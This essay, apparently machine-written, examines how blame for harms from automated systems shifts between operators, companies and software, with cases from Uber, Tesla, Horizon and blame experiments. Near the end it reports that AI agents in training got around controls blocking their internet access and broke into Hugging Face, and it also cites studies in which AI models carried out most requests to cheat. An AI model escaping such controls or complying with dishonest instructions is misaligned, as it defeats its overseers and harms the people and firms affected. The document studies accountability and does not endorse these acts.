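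The board's final report in November 2019 gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers badly and doing too little to keep them alert. The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash, so Vasquez had no colleague beside her who might have told her to look up.

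Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

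Vasquez was partly to blame. Watching the road was her job, and she was the last person who could have prevented the death. The police concluded that she had been streaming a television show, although she told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's screen. But Uber had chosen to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and rely on one person's attention, which could be expected to lapse. Vasquez's lapse was visible on a short video, while many employees had made Uber's choices over months. That difference helps explain the charges, but it is a poor guide to who contributed most to the death.

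### Using a process to hide a decision

A person in control can also move blame before any harm occurs, by letting some process appear to make the decision. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, compares this to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the income of a legitimate business. In its main example, the head of a university department has the authority to abolish a subject but does not want to face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, and when her colleagues complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

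On this account, a party launders its agency when it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some matter, such as the department's curriculum.
2. It gives another person, organisation or process a causal role in that matter.
3. It claims or implies that the other party or process has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far it caused the result itself.
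5. It therefore fails to give an adequate account of what happened.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose another head of department also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but appoints the committee because she believes staff should decide such things together. Her colleagues can still ask why she set it up, and she can answer truthfully.

The Houston school district meets all five conditions, according to Rubel and colleagues. In 2012 it set out to improve teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers, whom it identified using a company's proprietary software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. In each of the first three years, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the teachers whom the software rated ineffective lost their jobs. Teachers could not audit the calculation. The district would not correct an individual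 score, because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, and this might have changed other teachers' results. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court accepted their complaint that they had no real way to check their scores.

The district was responsible for hiring and firing, and it gave the software a large role in both. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But that progress is different from how much one teacher contributed to it, and the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that rankings based on such measures were unstable. So teachers were told they were ineffective because of scores that probably could not show it. The district should have explained why it chose to dismiss people on that basis.

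Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting, and a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. The judge mentioned the rating when giving him a sentence in the maximum range, even though the program's developer had said it was not designed for sentencing. On appeal, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge's other reasons, including Loomis's conduct and his behaviour under earlier supervision, supported it independently. The court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

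The sentence may still have been unfair, but Rubel and colleagues conclude that the judge did not launder his agency, because he remained answerable for it. They acknowledge that a judge may see the score first and then find reasons that fit it, and that neither the defendant nor the judge may know this has happened. Requiring judges to give reasons prevents them from hiding behind the program, but it cannot establish that those reasons led to their decisions.

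Under this account, people can also disagree about what counts as an adequate explanation. Rubel and colleagues think a party can launder its agency even if it was merely negligent and otherwise met its duties. That is a useful warning to organisations that never meant to deceive anybody, but it makes the accusation less serious than the comparison with money laundering suggests.

### Making the customer responsible by contract

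A company can also use a contract to decide who will be responsible. Companies that sell access to AI models usually do so on standard terms, which typically require the customer to judge whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The seller promises little about accuracy and limits what it will pay the customer if something goes wrong, often to about a year's fees. The customer may also agree to cover the seller's costs if someone sues over how the customer used the system (an indemnity).

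These terms can be reasonable. The hospital knows its patients and the developer doesn't, so the hospital is better placed to decide which cancellations need a doctor's approval. A developer that had to insure every possible use of a general-purpose model might refuse to sell it to hospitals.

But a clause can give a customer a duty without the means to perform it. The hospital bought the agent to save its staff from checking each cancellation. If the contract requires the hospital to review the output, and the developer keeps its test results to itself, the director has accepted responsibility for a danger he can't see. He may then add the duty to the night coordinator's job description, which makes her responsible for the risk even though she never negotiated any of the terms.

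Such terms generally can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to them. New York's highest court decided an early version of this question in 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* Donald MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer and was thrown out when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick argued that it owed him nothing because it had no contract with him. The court held that a manufacturer must take care if its product will be dangerous when badly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use it. Some laws also limit what a company can agree with its own customers. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

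Suppose the hospital pays the developer $400,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to that amount. The woman with the tumour sues, and a court awards her $3 million and finds the developer one-third at fault. The developer cannot use the limit against her, so it must pay her $1 million. It can then ask the hospital to repay the $1 million under the indemnity. If the hospital is insolvent, the developer bears the loss.

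The clause cannot bind the patient, but it may make it harder for her to find out what happened. If the hospital must repay whatever the developer loses, it has little reason to help her prove that the developer was careless. The two organisations may present a common defence, and the documents that would show who knew what about the ranking may stay in their files.

### Saying that the system acted on its own

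The way a company describes an event can move blame even if the description is accurate. Uber's drivers earn more when fares rise at busy times, and its app tells them when it expects a rise. If enough drivers respond, the shortage of drivers ends and fares return to normal. A driver can therefore follow the app to Times Square on New Year's Eve and earn only the ordinary rate. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said in 2015 that "we are not setting the price. The market is setting the price". Rubel and colleagues object that Uber, not the market, designed the fares and sent the message, and they class this as agency laundering. They don't class Uber's reminders that a driver is close to her earnings goal the same way, because the company was open about why it sent them.

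Facebook gave a similar explanation in 2017, when journalists at ProPublica found that its automated system would let them aim advertisements at people who described themselves as haters of Jews. The system also suggested further categories to make the audience bigger. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote about themselves, and Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. That was probably true, but it did not explain why Facebook had saved labour costs by selling the categories without having anyone review them.

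Statements such as "the agent cancelled the operations" and "the algorithm created the category" explain how an event happened but not why the company arranged things that way. Listeners may not notice the omission, partly because the agent or algorithm is the subject of the sentence and the sentence doesn't mention a director.

AI agents make this kind of description more plausible because they take actions that nobody chose individually. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did escape through an unknown flaw, but the people who set its task and limits still had decisions to explain. Some legislatures have begun to bar defendants from arguing in court that the AI acted on its own.

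A company can reasonably object that some behaviour really is unpredictable. Elish points out that engineers cannot program an automated system for every event it might meet, and that most accidents involve combinations nobody anticipated. If a hospital's managers tested the agent carefully and its behaviour still surprised them, it would be dishonest to make them say they had planned it. A rule that treated every mention of surprise as an evasion would also punish companies for telling regulators that their tests had missed a behaviour.

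Rubel and colleagues leave open whether there are real responsibility gaps, but they show how someone can misuse the idea. They adapt an example from Matthias in which a robot toy learns its way around a home and knocks over a small child. If the manufacturer sold the toy without testing for this and then said that machine learning was too opaque for anyone to foresee the injury, it would be using the supposed gap to hide its own part in the injury. A manufacturer that had run the tests could fairly say the same thing. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the company examined before release, what it found, and whether it limited the toy's size and speed.

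A company sometimes describes the same product in opposite ways. In 2016, the carmaker Tesla released a video of a car using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and told viewers that the driver was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. The footage later turned out to be staged. In August 2025, Tesla asked a judge to overturn a verdict about a fatal crash, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Autopilot's manual had always required an attentive driver, but someone who had seen the video might reasonably be confused about who was supposed to be in control.

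### Benavides v. Tesla

The crash behind that verdict happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in his Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. He bent down to find it and went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, where the limit was 45. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside it, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her.

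Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how Tesla usually blamed the driver in such cases. This had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver who sued had been drinking. McGee also seemed easy to blame. He had pressed the accelerator himself, and he was using Autopilot on a road where the instructions told drivers not to. The system disabled itself when a driver ignored its warnings too often, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on that drive.

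The same facts also counted against Tesla. Its instructions restricted Autopilot to divided highways without crossing traffic, but the car let him switch it on anywhere. A driver could cancel a strikeout by putting the car in park and then back into drive. In June 2025, a judge ruled that a jury could find the design defective on either ground, and allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Unlike in earlier cases, the people who were hurt had not been using the car and had accepted none of Tesla's warnings or terms.

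In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. This helped Tesla, because jurors could assign most of the fault to someone who was not there to contest it.

The verdict totaled $329 million, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Of that, $200 million was punitive damages and about $129 million was compensation for the victims. Tesla had to pay the punitive damages but only its 33 percent share of the compensation, $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, for a total of about $243 million. Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee instead of Tesla therefore saved the company about $1.3 million in compensation.

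Tesla asked the trial court to throw out the verdict. Its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) named McGee as the sole cause of the injuries and argued that the company had given extensive warnings. It also argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against the company itself. Three times $42.6 million is about $128 million, so this would cut the punitive award by more than a third. If the court also counted the driver's share, the limit would be three times the full $129 million, or $387 million, and the award would be well within it.

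Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 November 2026, it was still urging that court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Business groups made the best case for Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the driver, McGee, overrode the car's safety features by steering and accelerating, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The business groups reply that these features were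 not standard at the time, and that braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop suddenly for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. They also fear that if adding one safety feature exposes a company to liability for leaving out others, companies will add fewer.

The point about braking is sound, because a safety feature can also cause accidents, but it is harder to apply to the strikeout rule. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer wait before the driver could switch Autopilot on again would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that speculative, but a longer wait would have needed no new sensor. The family's lawyers also argue that McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disputes the claim about innovation, saying that liability gives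 companies a reason to build safer products.

Punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, whereas a share of fault compares the parties' contributions to one crash. A party that contributed a third of the cause can still have shown reckless disregard for other people. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) is therefore wrong to argue that it makes no sense to punish Tesla when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. Whether Tesla showed such disregard is still a fair subject for appeal, and $200 million in punitive damages is a very large sum for a company that, by its supporters' account, met every industry standard. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to erase the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida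 AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

### When the operator or user deserves the blame

McGee deserved much of the blame. He could see the road, he knew he was the driver, and the car had warned him repeatedly. He dropped his phone while calling an airline to book a flight, and nothing about Autopilot made him place that call. If the law excused drivers like him because a company had designed a tempting product, other road users would be less safe.

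It is fair to blame an operator or user who had enough information, time, skill and authority to prevent the harm, and who knowingly or carelessly failed to do so. The Therac-25 technicians could not tell that their screens were wrong. The pilots of Flight 447 had four minutes and, in principle, an easy remedy, but they had little practice at flying by hand, and a warning sounded when they did the right thing. Blaming them severely seems wrong, even though better pilots might have saved the plane. Vasquez could brake and had a clear duty to watch, and a long, dull shift is only a partial excuse.

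The foreseeability of a mistake matters more in judging the company than in judging the user. Tesla's records could show that one driver had been locked out of its driver-assistance system 23 times, and owners were sharing tips for fooling the system by wedging an orange into the steering wheel. The more often users make the same mistake, the harder it is to claim that each of them is a reckless exception, though being common doesn't make their conduct acceptable.

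Courts have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100 percent, because someone must pay a definite sum. Moral blame has no fixed total to divide. Vasquez pleaded guilty, but that does not reduce Uber's blame for disabling the brakes, nor does Uber's decision excuse her inattention. If investigators look for a single culprit, every fault they find in the operator seems to reduce the company's blame.

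The hospital's coordinator would be to blame if she had seen the word "tumour" on her screen before the texts went out and done nothing. The inquiry could then discipline her and still ask the director why nobody else was checking.

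## What experiments and surveys show about who gets blamed

If the inquiry disciplined the night coordinator, the patients' families might be satisfied or might still want to hear from the director. Economists and psychologists have studied how people divide blame in such cases, mostly through games played for small sums of money. Few of these experiments involve AI, and many measure only one of two effects that are easy to confuse.

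Delegating a decision to an AI agent can change what people do. A hospital director who would never cancel a cancer patient's operation himself might set up an agent that does. Delegation can also change who gets blamed, if the patients' families are less angry with the director because the agent chose whose operations to cancel. These effects can occur separately. The first makes harm more likely, and the second changes who faces consequences for it.

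### Handing a decision to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four, each with a decider, a delegate and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for himself and the delegate and one for each receiver. In some versions of the game, he could instead make the delegate choose between the two splits. Each point was worth about $2.40.

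One of the receivers could then give up a point to take as many as seven points from the other players. A receiver who had just got one point had to spend all of it to punish anybody. In the main version, which 144 students played, the receivers took these amounts on average:

| What happened | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
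| The decider handed over the choice, and the delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider handed over the choice, and the delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Handing over the choice cut the decider's punishment for an unfair split by about 70 percent. Many deciders seem to have expected this, since 56 percent handed over the choice when receivers could punish, compared with 17 percent when they could not. Handing over the choice also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

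Yet although delegation shifted the blame in this game, having the option to delegate hardly changed how often receivers lost out. When receivers could punish, the unfair split occurred in 39 percent of groups with the option and 38 percent without it. The two conditions had only 36 and 32 groups, though, and Bartling and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation did lead to more unfair outcomes. Their explanation was that the person who delegates feels less responsible, while the delegate feels that he is only carrying out orders.

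Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 other students play ten rounds in changing groups to test whether receivers would stop sparing deciders who delegated once they had seen it often enough. The receivers kept sparing them, and the deciders learned from this. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

### A measure of responsibility

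Bartling and Fischbacher also tried to predict whom the receivers would punish. Their measure depends on how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split above what an observer would have expected beforehand. We can work through it with the choices that students made in the main version of the game:

1. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is about 39 percent, because that is how often it happens.
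2. The decider hands over the choice. Delegates choose the unfair split 40 percent of the time, so the probability rises by about one percentage point.
3. The delegate chooses the unfair split, and the probability rises by another 60 points to 100 percent.
4. The decider's move accounts for about one point of the 61, so he bears about 2 percent of the responsibility and the delegate bears the rest.

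This measure alone explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 percent for a measure of how unkind each player's intentions were and 21 percent for a measure of how unequal the outcome was. The receivers still punished the decider more than the measure predicts, giving him a quarter of the two players' total punishment. Perhaps they thought he could and should have chosen the fair split.

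The measure would be a poor guide to who deserves blame, because it takes whatever people usually do as its starting point. If all 200 hospitals that bought the scheduling agent switched off the approval step, an observer would expect every director to do so. A director who did would not raise the probability of harm above what the observer already expected, so the measure would assign him no responsibility. People may really be this forgiving of common practice, which would help explain why an industry in which everyone skips the same precaution attracts so little anger.

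### Delegates who could not prevent the harm

The delegate in Zurich could have chosen the fair split, so it was reasonable to blame him when he did not. Oexl and a colleague tested an intermediary who had no fair option. Their decider could divide $20 equally, divide it in one of two unfair ways that differed only in which receiver lost more, or have the intermediary choose between the two unfair ways. Deciders who delegated still received less punishment, and earned more, than those who chose an unfair split directly. Receivers punished the intermediary more when he chose the split than when the decider did, even though he could not make it fair. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary merely started a random draw between the two unfair options.

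This is a laboratory version of the moral crumple zone, and it suggests that a meaningless choice can leave a person worse off than no choice. Suppose the hospital had asked its coordinator to pick one of two lists of 31 patients. She would have had no more power to keep the theatres open, but the families might have blamed her more than if she had only started the agent and it had picked the list.

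Oexl mentions a real example of delegating a decision. The drug company Merck sold the patent on a cancer drug to a small firm called Ovation, which raised the price more than tenfold. Merck probably expected a large increase, and the sale meant that it happened under another company's name.

An intermediary may reduce punishment without choosing anything. In Coffman's experiment in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), third parties punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer one when an intermediary stood between them, even if the intermediary was completely passive. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, found that people also blame others for outcomes that depend purely on luck. In their game, an agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment for someone else, who then decided how much money the agent would get. Agents received less when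 the lottery turned out badly for the person they served, even though they had no influence on the draw, and the blame did not depend on which option they had chosen.

Attempts to shift blame can also fail. *Shifting Blame?* reports an experiment in which a spokesperson sometimes announced how a decider had chosen to split money. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair splits that the spokesperson announced. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while deciders tended to explain why they needed the money. The receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to avoid blame.

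This conflicts with a rule that any go-between protects the person behind him. A possible explanation is that the Zurich delegate made the decision, while the spokesperson only delivered it. Receivers may accept that someone else decided but resent the decider sending someone else to apologise. If so, the hospital's director would not help himself by having the coordinator phone the patients to apologise.

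Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that these games measure blame only indirectly, through reactions to unequal shares of money. The Zurich results give this some support. When a decider chose the unfair split himself, 19 of 71 receivers took no money from anyone. Some may have thought it too expensive to punish him, but others may have seen nothing wrong with his keeping more of the money a university had handed out. Few people would be as tolerant of a delayed cancer operation.

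### When the delegate is a machine

In one version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the decider could hand the choice to a computerised die. The die produced the unfair split 40 percent of the time, the same rate as the human delegates, and everyone knew the odds. When it did, the receivers took 2.98 points from the decider, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unfair split himself. Delegating to the die reduced his punishment by about a third, a much smaller reduction than when he delegated to a person.

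In contrast, a later experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. Both results may be right. A manager can claim that she chose software because it makes fewer mistakes than her staff, but nobody can claim that a die is good at dividing money fairly. If that is the explanation, a machine's reputation for competence helps people avoid blame in the laboratory as it does in agency laundering.

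Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes. In each, a car controlled jointly by two drivers, either of which could be a person or a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and that national safety rules might work better than letting courts set the standard.

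Real cases fit this pattern loosely. Prosecutors charged only the driver after the Tempe crash, and the Florida jury gave the driver twice as large a share of the fault as Tesla. But that jury also imposed heavy punitive damages on the company. Jurors spend weeks hearing about the engineers and managers behind a car, while people in experiments read only a short description of a crash. People who blame the machine less than the driver may still blame its maker once they hear evidence about the maker's decisions.

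### What people ask machines to do

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent project on delegation to AI, studies how people behave when they delegate. It reports 13 experiments in four main studies. In the first two, with 597 and 801 participants, people rolled a die ten times in private and were paid one cent for each point they reported. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had lied about a particular roll.

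About 95 percent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people had a machine report for them, their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number, about half when they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, and about 15 percent when they only set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Both studies gave nearly the same figures.

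A participant who turned the dial towards profit never had to write that a two should become a six. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people do not have to spell out what they want. Similarly, the hospital's director could tell the agent to keep costs down without typing that it should cancel the patients who complained least.

In the second study, participants could choose whether to use the machine. The researchers had predicted that more people would use it when they could give it vague instructions, but about half used it either way. Those who used it cheated far more when they could be vague.

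Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In about a quarter of the instructions, people asked for some dishonesty, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. In a further study, participants earned money from a simple task and had to declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans to declare 85.0 percent. So how people gave instructions mattered much more than whether they gave them to a machine or a human.

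The human and machine agents differed far more in how they responded to dishonest requests. The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and about 60 percent in the tax game. General reminders about honesty helped somewhat, but explicitly banning the particular lie at the end of the user's instructions worked best. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the rates may be different now.

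None of these experiments included anyone who could blame or punish the participants, so we cannot learn from them whether a victim would have blamed the people who turned the dial to profit. The crash study measured whom people blame, but not whether drivers become careless because they expect to share the blame. A researcher would have to combine the two designs, for example by letting the Red Cross's supporters fine people whose AI agents had cheated on the tax. That experiment could show whether vague instructions also protect the person who gives them from blame or punishment.

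### How experts divide responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The specialists rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

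For each risk, they scored how responsible seven types of party were for addressing it and how vulnerable each was to it, on scales from one to five:

- **Developers of general-purpose AI.** Their median score for responsibility was four or five on nearly all the risks. They were moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.
- **Governments, regulators and standards bodies.** They also scored four or five for responsibility on most risks.
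- **Deployers.** The experts gave them moderate to high responsibility across many risks, with less agreement than at the top of the scale.
- **Companies that supply computing power and data.** They were minimally vulnerable to most risks, and comparatively few experts held them chiefly responsible.
- **Users and other affected people.** Both groups scored four or five for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but at most about three for responsibility.

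The experts thus see the people with the most to lose from AI as the least responsible for making it safe. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients depend on engineers, manufacturers and regulators. But those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which press the responsible parties to take care. Saeri and colleagues consider such pressure weak or missing for AI.

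These scores concern forward-looking responsibility. The researchers defined responsibility by combining who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A developer of a powerful model will score highly on ability almost by definition, so we cannot tell from its overall score how far the experts also thought it had a special obligation, or whom they would blame after a particular accident. Someone could consistently think that a carmaker has the main duty to make automated cars safer and that a driver who looked at his phone deserves most of the blame for one crash.

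The scores also cover broad categories of risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, such as AI-enabled weapons, deployers would act too late or on too small a scale. This argument is a weaker reason to focus on the developer when the harm came from a hospital switching off a safeguard.

The makeup of the panel may have affected the results. More than two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. Only twelve worked for a government, and the high scores for governments might look different if more had. Some members had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also say that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them.

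### From small games to companies and states

The sums in these experiments were tiny. A participant in the die game could earn at most 60 cents by lying on every roll. Köbis and colleagues answer that the same task predicts fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, so it seems to reflect how individuals behave outside the lab. It is harder to predict an organisation's behaviour from the task, because staff check one another, compete for promotion and sometimes leak documents.

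Other differences probably make it easier for organisations to avoid blame. Deciders in the Zurich experiment could not choose their delegates, whereas a company can look for one that will do what it wants. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Bartling and Fischbacher quote an American consulting firm that advertised temporary executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could start "untainted". The advertisement shows that the firm expected customers to want this service, but not that the service worked.

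But the director had a duty to his patients, while the players in the games owed each other only ordinary decency. People may be less willing to excuse someone who hands over a decision that was his job to make. Courts and inquiries also take months and can ask the director why he did it. The receivers in Zurich had to decide on the spot, and nobody explained the choice to them.

The results are hardest to apply to governments. Political scientists have long suspected that politicians use agencies and international bodies to carry out unpopular policies, and Bartling and Fischbacher quote Machiavelli advising princes to do something similar. But the deciders in their experiment delegated mainly when someone could punish them. A ruler who fears neither voters nor courts has less reason to blame an algorithm, so an official who says that a computer made the decision may be worried about having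 to answer to someone.

The researchers told all the receivers in Zurich who had made the choice and what the alternatives were. The hospital patients received only a text message and may never learn that the director had made a decision.

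## How control of the records decides who can be held to account

The woman with the tumour cannot question the director's decision if she never learns that he made one. A forum can judge only the evidence it can see, and whoever runs an autonomous system usually keeps the logs and test results, and often employs the only people who can interpret them.

To hold the director to account, she or someone acting for her would have to get through four stages:

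1. **Noticing the harm.** She knows that she lost her operation, but not that 30 other people lost theirs in the same four minutes. Only the hospital can see the pattern.
2. **Tracing it to a system.** The text message came from the hospital and did not mention an agent.
3. **Tracing it to a decision.** Somewhere in the software's settings is a record that someone switched off the approval step. She would need to know who did it, why, and what he had read beforehand.
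4. **Proving it.** She must then convince a court or regulator, which has its own rules about what counts as proof and who has to supply it.

The hospital can stop her at any of these stages without lying to anyone. If it deletes the agent's logs after 30 days to save storage, the logs will be gone by the time doctors discover in the sixth week that her tumour has spread.

### The Post Office and Horizon

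From 1999, the Post Office equipped its branches in Britain with Horizon, an accounting system that the computer company Fujitsu built and ran. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed most of these branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. It accused many sub-postmasters of theft or false accounting, and it investigated and prosecuted most of the cases itself, even though it was also the supposed victim. Hundreds of people knew that something was wrong with their accounts and suspected Horizon, but could not prove it.

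A sub-postmaster could see the figures on his own terminal, but Fujitsu kept the detailed transaction records and the list of known faults. The Post Office decided when to ask for them, and it insisted for years that nobody could change a branch's accounts from outside, although Fujitsu's engineers could.

Computer Weekly explains that until 2000, a 1984 act required anyone relying on computer evidence in an English court to prove that the computer had been working properly. In a letter, the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, that it would be difficult to prosecute unless courts presumed that computers were accurate. (GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* dates the letter to 1995, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* dates it to 1999.) Parliament repealed the rule, and courts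 then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. The accused could still challenge Horizon in theory, but Fujitsu held the evidence.

The presumption had a sensible purpose, which was to save lawyers from having to prove that ordinary machines worked when nobody doubted it. The Law Commission believed that most computer errors were either obvious or came from what people had typed in. But a system that is nearly always right can still be poor evidence in the cases that reach court. As an invented example, suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software creates a false shortfall once in 10,000 balances. That makes 624,000 balances and about 62 false shortfalls a year. If 62 sub-postmasters a year also steal, about half of the people under suspicion are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99 percent of the time.

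Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. When the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, he had to represent himself. In 2007 the judge held that it was up to Castleton to show that the accounts were wrong, and he lost. He had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

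The Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* gives a total of over 900 cases. Other public bodies also prosecuted sub-postmasters, including the benefits department, which brought about 100 cases. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that these cases were still awaiting review.

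Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2013, a barrister warned the Post Office that, in his view, a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had not disclosed faults he knew about. The Post Office did not tell the people it had convicted. Two years later, it dismissed the outside investigators it had hired to look into Horizon. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to prevent sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

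In 2019, 555 sub-postmasters won in the High Court, which found that Horizon contained defects that could create apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Even the inquiry could not get all the evidence it wanted. The lawyer who ran the Post Office's legal department from 2015 to 2019 refused the chair's request to question her, and he had no adequate means of compelling her because she is not British and lives in Australia. The solicitors' regulator later referred her to a disciplinary tribunal for refusing, and the tribunal certified that she had a case to answer.

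In January 2025, the government published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, asking for views on changing the presumption. In its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it acknowledged that Horizon had shown the presumption to be flawed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face was much better equipped than a sub-postmaster. When AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, it noticed, stopped them and told the public within days. It had traced the harm to AI agents, but OpenAI held the evidence about why they were there.

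The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The later investigations found that hundreds of agents took part, though the earlier account suggests that one escaped agent acted alone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get around the controls that block their internet access | An internal OpenAI team notices at about this time |
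| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test | Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
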